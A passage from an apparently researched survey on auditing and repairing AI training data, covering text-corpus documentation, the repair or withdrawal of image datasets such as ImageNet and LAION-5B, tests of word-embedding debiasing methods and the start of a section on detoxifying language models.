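Outsiders did most of these audits after the corpora were already in use. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) had proposed that builders document their datasets themselves, just as manufacturers supply a datasheet with every electronic component listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions cover why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected and cleaned it, and whether they kept the raw data. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the answers because the questions were partly meant to make builders think about their choices while they could still change them.

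Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, applied this argument to web-scale text. They pointed out that OpenAI had shown its GPT-3 filter removed unintelligible pages but had not measured what else it removed. Before the C4 audit appeared, they also predicted that C4's word list would suppress online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people, since it includes words such as "twink". They used the term "documentation debt" for data that is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. To avoid it, they proposed that builders budget for documentation and collect only as much data as they can document within that budget.

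One objection to documenting web datasets in detail is their size. At one minute per page, reading C4's 365 million documents would take about 3,000 people a full working year. Much of the information that belongs in a datasheet, such as who wrote each text, is not available for web pages. Luccioni and Viviano found that most research institutions lack the resources to analyze all of Common Crawl, even with automated methods, and called for methods that scale.

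Later projects partly answered the objection. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 languages, with a documentation card for each component rather than each page. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports automatic counts of toxic language and personal data across several corpora, including an estimated 7.6 million email addresses in C4. Such counts are subject to the detectors' errors and don't involve the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted. But they make it practical to follow the advice of Dodge and colleagues, who asked builders to describe a corpus's sources, its text and the text they excluded. Some builders have also stopped deleting text on weak evidence. *GlotCC* (2024) describes a corpus for minority languages that, like OSCAR, labels adult websites without removing them, mainly because the list of such sites contains false positives.

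Auditing filters has not become standard among model developers. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones often follow a documentation template but describe their filters only in general terms.

### From a corpus to a model's behaviour

Dodge and colleagues wrote that models trained without the removed pages would perform poorly on text by and about minorities. This is plausible, but an audit alone cannot show it, and they did not train any models to test it.

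Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with the behaviour of a version of T5 fine-tuned to answer questions. They gave the model 294,000 questions that forced a choice between two ethnic groups, for example which of two women was a bad driver. Its answers favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab" more strongly than most other groups. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The model's bias was in the same direction as this difference, but Dodge and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown a causal link, and the fine-tuning data could also have contributed.

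More text in a dialect would not necessarily help its speakers either. Deas and colleagues' annotators judged 28.9% of the African American English left in C4 inappropriate for a model to produce and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes, though they agreed little on either question. They also thought about half of the texts with features of the dialect were probably not written by native speakers. Some of these texts came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

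The same uncertainty applies to the toxic text that filters missed. Luccioni and Viviano considered even small amounts of it a risk, but they also noted that a model might combine several harmless examples into something offensive. If so, removing every flagged page would not be enough.

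## Image datasets that were audited, repaired or withdrawn

Between 2019 and 2024, the owners of several well-known image datasets changed them or took them offline after close inspection of their contents. An image dataset pairs each picture with a label or caption, so an audit can find fault with the picture, the words or the pairing. Because many of the people pictured are recognisable, an audit can also object that they did not consent, a complaint that audits of text seldom raise. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) listed six large collections that include people and entered zero for all six in the column for pictures taken with consent.

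### ImageNet's categories for people

Academic researchers built ImageNet in 2009. It holds 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories, which they took from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning. They ran each noun through image search engines and paid online workers to select the pictures that matched. Most research uses a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). The full dataset has 2,832 categories of people.

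ImageNet's makers had filtered WordNet by dropping every noun whose definition carried a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but this missed insults that WordNet's editors had not marked. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew attention to the labels that remained. Their *Excavating AI* describes a photograph of a young man drinking beer in the category "alcoholic, alky, dipsomaniac" and one of a smiling woman in a bikini under a string of sexual insults. They also built a website, ImageNet Roulette, that found the faces in a visitor's photo and gave each one the closest label. According to Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019), some visitors got "woman" or "microeconomist" and many got something racist. The website showed that a model trained on these categories will apply them to strangers, but not that any product in use did so. Most models never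 learned from the full set of person categories.

ImageNet's owners had started their own review before the website drew many visitors. According to *Towards Fairer Datasets*, a notice on the project's site, they ended full downloads in January 2019 and submitted a paper in August. For that paper, which has the same title (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), twelve graduate students read the names of all 2,832 categories. They marked names that were offensive in themselves and names, such as those of a religion or a sexual orientation, that could offend when applied to the wrong person. They judged 1,593 categories (56%) unsafe, and these held 600,040 pictures, about half of the pictures of people.

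The team then asked whether a photograph can show what each label describes. Nobody can see that a person is a philanthropist, so a worker choosing pictures of one will fall back on a stereotype. Only 158 of the 1,239 remaining categories passed this test. The owners planned to delete the 1,593 unsafe categories, but merely recommended that anyone training models on pictures of people use only the 158 that passed.

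Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) report in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* that ImageNet's owners removed images in the offensive categories. By March 2021 the full dataset was available for download again, on a new website that ImageNet (2021) announced.

Crawford and Paglen welcomed the plan as a first step in a statement printed by The Art Newspaper (2019), but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would settle the deeper problems. The review gives some support to this doubt. Twelve students in one department decided which labels were unsafe, and the paper on the review acknowledges that offensiveness is subjective and that even a "safe" label may be one that nobody should infer from a face. The repair also covered only ImageNet. Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of the 1,593 categories judged unsafe in Tencent ML-Images, a collection of 18 million pictures that also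 used WordNet.

### Blurring the faces

ImageNet's popular 1,000-category subset had few offensive labels for people, but its photos included a great many bystanders. Prabhu and Birhane used commercial reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a face on the web, and easily found the names of women in ImageNet's beach and underwear pictures, some of whom were teachers or professors.

Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) responded in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* by finding and blurring the faces. Amazon's face detection software marked the faces, then online workers corrected its mistakes. The corrections mattered most for pictures of animals. In 50 pictures of gorillas, the software made 32 false detections, and seven remained after correction. The final count was 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures, or 17% of all the pictures.

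The team trained a range of image-recognition models on the original pictures and again on the blurred ones, then scored each model by how often the right label was among its five best guesses. Blurring lowered this score by 0.4 percentage points on average, and by 0.7 at most. Covering the faces with a grey patch, which removes more information, lowered it by 0.7 points on average. Models trained on blurred pictures also did about as well as those trained on the originals when adapted to four further tasks. The drops are small because most of the categories are objects and animals, and a model can recognise a beer bottle without seeing the face of the person holding it.

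Yang and colleagues warned that blurring faces does not guarantee privacy, since people and software can sometimes identify a person from height or clothing. ImageNet's creators still planned to drop the unblurred version, according to VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact on accuracy*.

### Tiny Images

Researchers at MIT and New York University had built 80 Million Tiny Images with far less checking. A program collected pictures from search engines for about 76,000 WordNet categories and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. Prabhu and Birhane found that nobody had audited the dataset. Some categories were named with racial and misogynistic slurs, and VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set due to racist and offensive content* reports nearly 2,000 pictures under one racist slur. The dataset also included pornographic pictures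 taken without consent.

The owners withdrew it permanently in the summer of 2020, within days of a reporter's questions. In a statement reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020), they apologised and asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. They said that there were too many pictures, and that the pictures were too small for people to recognise easily, so inspection by hand, "even if feasible", could not guarantee the removal of every offensive image.

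This explains why the owners could not clean the pictures, but not why they left the labels unchecked. The list of 76,000 names was about 27 times as long as the one the ImageNet students read, so checking it would have been tedious but possible. Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels* reports an interview in which Antonio Torralba, one of the makers, conceded that the lab should have screened the labels by hand. Deleting the bad labels in 2020 would still have left an unknown number of pornographic pictures filed under harmless words.

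Two small, popular test sets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, were drawn from Tiny Images and remained in use after it was withdrawn. The face-blurring study of 2021 used CIFAR-10 as one of its four further tasks. CIFAR-10's ten categories are all animals or vehicles, so it did not include the slurs from Tiny Images, but it shows that parts of a dataset can be widely reused before anyone examines the whole.

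### Face datasets that stayed in use

Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 for research on face recognition. It contained more than 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, and its users included military researchers and the Chinese companies SenseTime and Megvii. Many of the people labelled as celebrities were fairly ordinary, and nobody had asked for their consent. Microsoft took the dataset down in April 2019 without an announcement. When the Financial Times enquired in June, the company said it had done so "because the research challenge is over".

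In the same month that Microsoft removed its dataset, researchers at Duke University removed DukeMTMC, a set of videos of people walking across the campus. One of its creators later apologised for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects.

Blurring faces took little away from ImageNet, which is mostly used to train models to recognize objects and animals, such as chairs and dogs. The same repair would have made little sense for MS-Celeb-1M, a face recognition dataset, because its usefulness depended on the faces.

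To find out what the withdrawals achieved, Peng and colleagues analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC or a third face dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild. Among papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC. They sampled about a fifth of the relevant papers, so the full numbers would be around 270 and 365. These estimates are probably too low, because the team had no complete list of datasets derived from the originals.

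Most of the continued use was through such derivatives. Of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC, 72 were through a derivative, and 63 of those were through a single one, a set of cropped images of people for recognising the same person on different cameras. The original MS-Celeb-1M files were still available on a file-sharing site for academics, and 20 code repositories still offered models trained on the dataset. Microsoft's licence had allowed only non-commercial research, but Peng and colleagues found 18 repositories that released such models under licences permitting commercial use.

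Peng and colleagues give two explanations for the continued use: the data had already spread beyond the owners' reach, and the owners never clearly told people to stop using it. Microsoft's remark that the challenge was finished gave researchers no reason to look for another dataset. The count cannot separate these explanations, because neither withdrawal came with a clear instruction to stop. MIT's statement on Tiny Images did include one, but Peng and colleagues did not measure its effect.

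Labeled Faces in the Wild remained available, but in 2019 its creators added a disclaimer against using it to judge whether an algorithm is fit for commercial use. Peng and colleagues nevertheless identified four commercial systems that advertised their scores on it.

### LAION-400M and its first audit

LAION, a nonprofit organisation, wanted to make an open version of the private collection on which OpenAI had trained CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. LAION-400M, released in 2021, is a list of 414 million captioned web links from which users download the pictures themselves. LAION took the pairs from Common Crawl and automatically discarded those to which CLIP gave a similarity score below 0.3. This quality filter checks only how well the caption fits the picture, so a pornographic picture with an accurate caption passes.

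Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, typed harmless words into the dataset's search page and got pornography back for many words connected with women, including words for "aunt" and "grandmother". The search page ranked its results with CLIP, so the fault might have lain in the ranking. To check, they went to the captions directly and counted how many pairs with a given word also had a sexual term in the caption or web address. They then looked at how LAION's own automatic flag had rated those pairs. ("Desi" is a word for people and things from South Asia.)

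| Word in caption | Pairs | With a sexual term | Of these, flagged by LAION as explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 (1.4%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 (9.9%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 (8.6%) |

LAION had estimated that under 1% of the dataset was explicit, and these figures suggest that its flag missed a lot of explicit material. But the auditors' test was also crude. Their seven terms included "hot" and "adult", and if the program matched parts of words, "hot" would also have caught "photo" and "hotel". The percentages in the third column are therefore probably too high, but the pornography on the search page is separate evidence of the problem. Birhane and colleagues concluded that dataset builders need to filter pictures and captions together.

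### Finding illegal images in LAION-5B without looking at them

LAION's next dataset, LAION-5B, had 5.8 billion links, and developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image generators. In September 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began searching the dataset for child sexual abuse material. He explained in Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that an outside party had reported finding some but had been unable to get anyone to act.

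Most American institutions may not lawfully view child abuse images, even to confirm what they are. Thiel's team therefore relied on hashes, short codes that a program computes from a file to identify it. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes for images they have already identified. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, depends on how the picture looks and can still match after someone has resized it. The team sent links to images to a PhotoDNA service, which reported the matches. The Stanford Internet Observatory's summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, states that the researchers viewed no abuse content and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

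This kind of matching has high precision, but it can find only images that have already been catalogued. To find others, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) also used classifiers and searched for images that closely resembled known matches, then sent the candidates to outside bodies for verification. The search found over 3,000 suspected items, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008. The confirmed items amount to about one in every 5.8 million links.

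LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023. It said that it had filtered both datasets for such material before release, but that the filters had missed some links. LAION (2024) also objected that Stanford had known of the findings for weeks or months, while LAION learned of them from a Bloomberg reporter one day before publication, so the links stayed up longer than necessary. This is a fair objection to how the problem was disclosed, but Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) notes that developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April.

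### Re-LAION-5B

In August 2024 LAION published a repaired version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION had stored hashes of the LAION-5B images in early 2023 for another purpose, so it could compare them with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and 3,114 from Thiel, without anyone opening a link. It removed 2,236 matching links, along with others that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information. About 5.5 billion pairs remained.

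The two sides disagree about how much the first search missed. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reasoned that the dataset probably held thousands more because Thiel had examined only part of it. LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and thinks more than half of those links were already dead.

LAION's own figures make this bound look less strict. The 16.2 million hashes from the two organisations produced 1,147 matches, while Thiel's 3,114 produced 1,714. If the total of 2,236 counts each link once, at least 1,089 links, nearly half of those LAION removed, matched only Thiel's list. Some of those pictures may have been altered copies of catalogued ones, and others may have been new to the organisations. Nobody has a list of what the organisations and Thiel both missed. As LAION also states, the bound covers only material known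 to these organisations in July 2024.

LAION-5B came with an automatic score from 0 to 1 for how likely each picture was to be unsafe. The exercise showed that most of the illegal images had scored above 0.99 but had stayed in the dataset. For the new version, LAION dropped every pair that scored above 0.95 and also had suspicious words in its text, about 65 million in all. A stricter version drops 176 million pairs, about 3% of the original, including most of the legal pornography. Labelling adult pages and letting users decide whether to filter them out, as the OSCAR project did for text, is much riskier when some of the labelled material is illegal to possess.

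Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete whatever is missing from the new one. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links, the same comparison would have produced a directory of abuse images. The larger cut also hides those links among tens of millions of other deleted ones.

### Copies and trained models

This comparison tool is the main advantage of repair over withdrawal. Re-LAION-5B gives people who hold the old data both a replacement and a way to clean what they have, whereas Microsoft offered users of MS-Celeb-1M neither. Researchers can also still inspect a repaired dataset. Crawford and Paglen worried that when a dataset disappears, researchers can no longer study what systems trained on it learned from it.

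Repair depends on having something manageable to check, such as 2,832 category names or a list of hashes. It also does nothing about consent. ImageNet's review gave the people in its remaining pictures no more say over their inclusion, and withdrawing MS-Celeb-1M was the only remedy that addressed the complaint of people whose faces were in it.

Repairing or withdrawing a dataset does not change a model that has already learned from it. PyTorch and Keras, two widely used programming toolkits, supply models trained on ImageNet, and correcting the dataset does not alter those models' weights. In Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, the child safety nonprofit Thorn names Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a model whose builders meant well but whose training data can contain abuse images. Thorn adds that other people can fine-tune such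 a model to produce more of them.

The number of illegal links is not a measure of how much they contributed to the generator's abilities. A model that has learned from legal pornography and from ordinary pictures of children might combine the two, as Luccioni and Viviano had suggested could happen with text. In that case the 2,236 deletions would matter a great deal to the victims but would change the model's abilities little, and the removal of adult material in the stricter version might change them more. A developer can train again on the repaired data, at the full cost of training. Thorn suggests that hosting sites take down the older models, but people would still have the copies they have already downloaded.

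## Tests of debiased word embeddings

From 2016, some researchers edited word embeddings directly instead of changing the data they were learned from. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, which researchers can edit with a little algebra, and anyone can check what the edit left behind. Erasing a concept from a model's internal numbers was also a forerunner of unlearning, and "The WMDP Benchmark", a 2024 paper on weapons knowledge, cited it as earlier work.

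### Counting stereotypes and measuring associations

Programs usually compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "queen" and "king", so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to x" by adding and subtracting vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried this on a popular embedding with 300-number vectors trained on Google News articles. When they replaced "king" with "computer programmer", the answer was "homemaker".

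"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" (2016) counted gender stereotypes in a word embedding by automatically searching for pairs of similar words whose vectors differed in nearly the same direction as those for "she" and "he". Ten American crowd workers rated each of the top 150 pairs. At least half of the raters called 29 pairs (19%), such as nurse and surgeon, stereotyped and 72 pairs, such as queen and king, appropriate.

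Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced a measure that needs no raters, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to detect associations that people may not report. WEAT takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as men's and women's names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as words about careers and families. Each target word w gets a score for how much closer it is to A than to B:

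s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size compares the two target sets:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose two men's names score 0.2 and 0.1 and two women's names score −0.1 and −0.2. The means differ by 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.16, so the effect size d is about 1.9. A debiasing method that divided every association score by ten would leave d unchanged. A separate test shuffles the target words between X and Y to see how often chance produces a difference this large.

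Caliskan and colleagues found that an embedding trained on ordinary web text reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had measured in people. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote that people could use their debiased embeddings in applications "without amplifying gender bias". But Caliskan's colleague Narayanan, in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, advised against trying to "sanitize or eliminate" biases. He preferred to treat them as part of the language and to decide explicitly what a system may do with them.

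### Hard debiasing, step by step

Bolukbasi and colleagues' main method, which they called hard debiasing, starts by finding a gender direction. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and computed the direction that accounted for most of the variation in these differences. This direction, scaled to length 1, is g.

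They then separated words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother", from words that ought to be neutral. With the help of dictionary definitions they picked 218 gendered words by hand, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million terms. The method replaces every other word w with

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Here w · g is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and it measures how far w points along g. The method then rescales w′ to length 1. Finally, it adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along g, which puts every neutral word at the same distance from both.

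Take an embedding with only two coordinates, in which g = (1, 0) and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, so

w′ = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

which becomes (0, 1) after stretching. "Nurse" now has no component along the gender direction.

Hard debiasing reduced the share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 analogies in the real embedding from 19% to 6%. "He is to doctor as she is to x" gave "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by less than half a point. But the analogy test selects pairs that line up with "she" and "he", and hard debiasing removes almost exactly that direction from neutral words. The drop to 6% therefore confirms that the method works as intended, but it is little evidence about gender information in the other directions.

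Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could affect the similarity between words that are not explicitly gendered, which they called indirect bias. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. Debiasing reduced indirect bias in the examples they looked at, but they had no independent measure of how much there should be, so they could not tell how much remained.

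### What Gonen and Goldberg recovered

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested the debiased embedding without relying on the gender direction. They chose the 500 words that leaned most female and the 500 that leaned most male before debiasing, leaving out words on the list of gendered terms. A standard algorithm then sorted the debiased vectors into two clusters without seeing any labels. The clusters matched the original leaning of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing.

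They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and had it predict which gender each of the other 4,000 had leaned toward before debiasing. It was right for 88.88% of them, compared with 98.25% in the original embedding. A second debiasing method, which gathered gender information during training into one coordinate that users could then drop, did no better overall. With that method, clustering recovered 85.6% of the leanings and the classifier 96.53%.

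Splitting the second coordinate of "nurse" in two shows how the information survives. The embedding would then have three coordinates, the first of which is still gender. The second is positive for words from text about care and office work and negative for words from text about command and construction. The third covers everything else. In the training text, the first two tend to rise and fall together.

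| Word | Original vector | After removing the gender part | After stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| captain | (−0.6, −0.48, 0.64) | (0, −0.48, 0.64) | (0, −0.6, 0.8) |
| architect | (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.8, 0.6) |

The gender coordinate is now zero for all four words, but the sign of the second coordinate still separates them perfectly. Stretching the vectors has increased that coordinate's magnitude. "Nurse" also remains much closer to "receptionist" (cosine 0.96) than to "captain" (0.28).

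Gonen and Goldberg found the same pattern among professions. They counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours had leaned male in the original embedding. After hard debiasing, this count still correlated with the profession's original bias at 0.606, down from 0.747.

Some of the recovered information is ordinary meaning. The most female-leaning words on their list included "bra" and "breastfeeding" as well as "sassy", and a useful embedding has to relate "breastfeeding" to motherhood. The 88.88% therefore reflects more than stereotyping, and it comes from the most biased words rather than the whole vocabulary. Still, Bolukbasi and colleagues had set out to reduce gender associations among neutral words. Gonen and Goldberg were also worried about a program that learns from past biased decisions how to sort job applications. It can penalise any word that is more common in women's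 applications, whether or not the link is a stereotype.

In "Lipstick on a Pig" (2019), Gonen and Goldberg concluded that debiasing mostly hid the bias. Information is hidden if one measure no longer detects it but another method can still recover it, and it is removed only if no test can recover it.

### Projecting again and again

In response, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), including Gonen and Goldberg, learned the directions from data in *Null It Out*. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), first trains a linear classifier, which predicts from a weighted sum of the coordinates, to tell female-leaning words from male-leaning ones. It then removes the direction the classifier used, with the same formula as hard debiasing, and trains a new classifier on what is left. These steps repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common label.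 In the example above, a classifier trained on the debiased vectors would use the second coordinate, and removing it would leave "nurse" and "captain" both at (0, 0, 0.8).

On a different embedding, 35 rounds of this cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, about chance. Learning the directions mattered more than removing many of them. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions from hand-picked pairs such as "she" and "he" lowered it only to 80.7%. The edited vectors also matched people's judgements of word similarity more closely.

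A small neural network, which can combine coordinates in more complicated ways than a linear classifier can, still recovered the words' gender leaning with 85.0% accuracy. The kind of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used scored no better than chance on the same vectors, so anyone who repeated only their test would have thought the information was gone. Professions also kept most of their old neighbours, and the correlation between their original bias and the bias of their neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues had aimed only to block linear classifiers, and they warned that users must still verify the result.

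Each round of INLP also discards a little more of the embedding. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average vectors blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the embeddings of other words less.

### LEACE and its guarantee

*LEACE* (2023), a paper from EleutherAI and three other institutions, proved that no linear predictor of group membership can do better than the best constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector.

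One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average vector. The theorem covers convex losses, the kind of penalty that training usually minimises, for which the penalty at the average output is never higher than the average penalty. The predictor therefore does at least as well if every word in a group moves to that group's average. If the groups have the same average, all the words end up at one point, where the predictor can only give one answer.

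Hard debiasing fails this criterion in the worked example. After debiasing, the vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" average (0, 0.7, 0.7), while those for "captain" and "architect" average (0, −0.7, 0.7). Removing the second coordinate as well makes the averages equal.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalises the averages with the smallest possible change to the vectors, as measured by mean squared distance:

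r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors. W rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes only that part. With two groups, this removes a single direction. When *LEACE* compared the methods on grammatical categories in BERT, an early language model, its own method removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information detectable by a linear classifier.

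The guarantee is exact, but gender can still be recovered in several ways. For example, half of the female-leaning words could sit at −1 on one coordinate and half at +1, while all the male-leaning words sit at 0. Both averages are 0, so the words meet the condition, but a neural network can still learn to classify every word correctly by checking whether its value is far from 0.

Even a linear score can do better than guessing in this example if it is judged by accuracy, which is not a convex loss. Calling every word above 0.5 female-leaning classifies half of the female-leaning words and all of the male-leaning ones correctly. If the groups are equally large, that is 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that measures of how well a score ranks people can stay above chance even when the averages are equal.

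Averages that are equal over a whole dataset can also differ within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues had pointed out that gender might be recoverable among nurses even if it is not recoverable across all professions, so in some experiments they trained each classifier on people from a single profession.

This probably explains a result that *LEACE* reports for short biographies. After its method edited BERT's vectors, linear classifiers could predict gender from them no better than chance, while the accuracy of a program that predicted professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The study also measured the gap between men and women in how often the program identified their profession correctly. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the program to the edited vectors. The gap compares men and women within each profession, where the guarantee does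 not apply.

*LEACE* also applied the method to every layer of several language models to measure how much they relied on part-of-speech information. For one of them, LLaMA 7B, the average error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model clearly relied on the erased information. It was an open question whether a model trained with this erasure in place would learn to store the information in a nonlinear form. The paper conjectured that blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors is impossible without detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

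### Whether the scores predict bias in applications

People who use embeddings care more about whether their own program treats people differently than about what a classifier can extract from the embedding. By 2020, about a third of research papers on bias in language technology were about embeddings, and many used WEAT to judge whether a method worked. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no earlier study confirming that better WEAT scores made applications fairer.

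The researchers made embeddings more or less biased, either by changing the balance of sentences in the training text or by adjusting the word vectors after training. They measured each embedding's bias with WEAT, then measured the bias of a program that used it. One kind of program identified whom a pronoun refers to. Such a program might make more mistakes when "she" refers to a farmer than when "he" does. The other kind detected hate speech in English and Spanish. The tests covered hundreds of trained models and two ways of building embeddings.

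Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation between WEAT scores and bias in applications on the pronoun task with one type of embedding, and none with the other. For English hate speech they found no overall correlation, partly because the two ways of changing the bias sometimes had opposite effects. In Spanish, gender bias in the applications never rose with the WEAT score, and in one setting it fell as the score rose. They left out hard debiasing because they expected it to change WEAT without changing the applications, so their results come from methods they thought were more likely to affect both.

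Part of the mismatch came from the choice of words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT lists drawn from the application tests themselves. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but remained weak or absent for hate speech. A good correlation may also depend on matching the data in this way. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined an internal measure of a language model's bias that had correlated strongly with bias in an application, and found that the correlation vanished when the measure was computed on a different dataset (r² = 0.025, where 1 would be a perfect fit). *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that other internal measures, including a 2019 version of WEAT for whole sentences, can disagree with one another and can change while a system's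 behaviour stays the same.

Two measures of bias can be strongly correlated without reaching zero at the same point. In the 2024 analysis, when the pronoun program used an embedding with a WEAT score of 0, its F1 score still differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Because a measure can reach zero while the information it is meant to detect remains, later tests of unlearned models also checked whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

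## Detoxifying trained language models

Language models trained on web text sometimes produce abusive text even when nobody asks for it. Around 2019, researchers began trying to correct this in existing models without retraining them from scratch. One benchmark and one automatic scorer soon became the usual way to measure success.

### The benchmark

*RealToxicityPrompts*, the 2020 paper that also counted toxic pages in GPT-2's training data, is mainly a test for models. The team took about 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each in half. The first half, about 12 tokens on average, is the prompt. The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective API scores the toxicity of each one from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that provides this free service, defines a toxic comment as a rude,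 disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on harmless ones, and its toxicity probability was 0.88 and 0.48, respectively.

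These figures describe the worst of 25 attempts, so a single continuation is much less risky than they may suggest. If every continuation of a harmless prompt had the same chance q of counting as toxic, then

1 − (1 − q)²⁵ = 0.48

which makes q about 2.6%. Some prompts are riskier than others, so the true average is somewhat higher. Even at 2.6%, a service that completed a million harmless sentences a day would produce 26,000 toxic ones by the scorer's count.

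The team also checked Perspective's scores by hand. They agreed with it on 88 of 100 web documents but only 80 of 100 texts by GPT-2. Perspective was trained on comments from news sites and Wikipedia, which differ from a model's half-finished sentences.

### Retraining, banning words and steering

The simplest way to detoxify a model is to train it further on clean text. *RealToxicityPrompts* did this with about 150,000 documents that Perspective had rated among the least toxic in OpenWebText. It also tested a word filter, which gives every word on a list zero probability when the model chooses its next word. The list was the one Google had used to clean C4.

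Other methods leave the model's weights alone and steer its choice of words. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) introduced one called PPLM, which follows the rule

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) p(a | x)

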